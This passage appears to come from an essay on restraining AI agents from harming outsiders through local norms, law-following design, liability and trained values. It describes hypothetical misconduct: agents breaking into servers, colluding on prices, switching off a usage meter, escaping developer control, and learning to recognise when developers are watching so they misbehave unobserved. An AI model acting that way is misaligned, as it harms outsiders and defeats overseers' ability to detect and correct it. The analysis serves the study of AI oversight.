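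Local norms protect outsiders only if the community cares about those outsiders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had their own community, which encouraged the attack. An agent in a price-fixing cartel would learn that keeping prices high is appropriate. Designers who rely on this method must therefore decide which community's disapproval an agent should learn from. Under the non-imposition principle, that community would include the people who bear the cost.

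### Following the law

Law is one source of norms that protect strangers. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break an important body of law, even when their principals order them to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to a principal and have no other restraint. A human employee may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI henchman would have neither. O'Keefe and his coauthors think the law could give AI agents duties without giving them rights, so their proposal does not depend on Salib and Goldstein's.

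Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, so a law-following agent would leave the server alone even if its principal offered to pay for the damage. For many other harms, the law works more like a charge than a prohibition. A company that causes an accident, for example, may have to pay compensation but can stay in business. An agent that followed the law would be bound by both kinds of rule, which draw on a good deal of legal experience about which harms to permit.

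An AI system built to follow the law would also inherit the law's gaps. Competing firms that keep prices high without any agreement often break no law, so the pricing agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments might count as law-abiding. Different countries' laws conflict, and legislators wrote most of them before an agent could act a million times a day.

Liability approaches the problem through the people behind the agent. Codreanu (2026), in *Cooperation After the Algorithm*, points out that AI systems can't lose a licence, pay damages or go to prison, so people and institutions bear the consequences of their mistakes. Relying on an AI system makes sense only if

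value of its information − cost of consulting it − remaining expected liability > 0.

Suppose a lawyer gains 50 by using a chatbot for research and spends 10 to use it. If the chatbot has a 2 per cent chance of inventing a precedent, which would cost the lawyer 5,000 in penalties and lost reputation, the expected result is 50 − 10 − 100 = −60. Checks that reduced the chance to 0.5 per cent would make it 50 − 10 − 25 = 15. Codreanu's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case in which the lawyer suffered the consequences of a chatbot's inventions. Codreanu wants the organisations that deploy AI systems to bear more of this risk, and calls those that push it onto their users "structural defectors". Nobody has yet tested the framework, and Codreanu admits that it doesn't fully address the imbalance of power between developers and the communities they affect.

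The inequality includes an outsider's loss only if the law makes somebody pay for it. Because owners won't trace every break-in, the law would also have to multiply the payment, as Lester's rule does. Even a multiplied payment fails if the damage exceeds what the company owns. A company worth 100 can lose at most 100, whether a disaster costs others 100 or 10,000, unless the law makes it buy insurance first.

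Liability and law-following work better together than either does alone. A principal who must pay for an agent's break-ins has a reason to choose one that refuses to commit them, and to pay for tests of whether it refuses. If a principal decides that the occasional fine is worth it, a law-following agent would still refuse to break in.

### When nobody can punish the agent

Charges don't deter an agent that expects to escape every sanction. If the weather agent can switch off the meter that records its use of the server, its charge falls from 6 to zero. Ng and colleagues admit that their mechanism needs agents of roughly comparable power. If a single superintelligence were more powerful than everyone else combined, no one could force it to stop making paperclips. Liability has the same limit, and so do local norms if an agent follows them only to avoid disapproval. Fines might still lead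 a developer to build better agents, but they can't restrain an agent that has already escaped its developer's control.

The other methods try to change what the agent cares about. An AI that gave other people's losses ten times the weight of gains would turn down a gain of 10 from the break-in even if no one could see it. The drive Omohundro describes, to keep one's present goals, would then be useful because it would give the AI a reason not to remove that weight. The same is true of an agent that wants to obey the law for its own sake.

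Non-imposition is hard to train, because developers can penalise only the harm they detect. Suppose they catch a quarter of break-ins during training and set the penalty at 24, so the average penalty per break-in is 6. An agent that learns to give weight to the owner's loss will do well in training, but one that learns to recognise when the developers are watching will do better, because it can break in the rest of the time without being penalised.

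The difference between penalizing an action and prohibiting it also matters more for a very powerful agent. Such an agent might gain thousands or millions from what people own, and no fixed penalty coefficient will outweigh every such gain. A prohibition doesn't weaken as the stakes grow, provided the agent can't influence what counts as a violation. A law-following superintelligence that could write the laws, or persuade a legislature to write them, could legalize the break-in and then use the server without breaking any rule.
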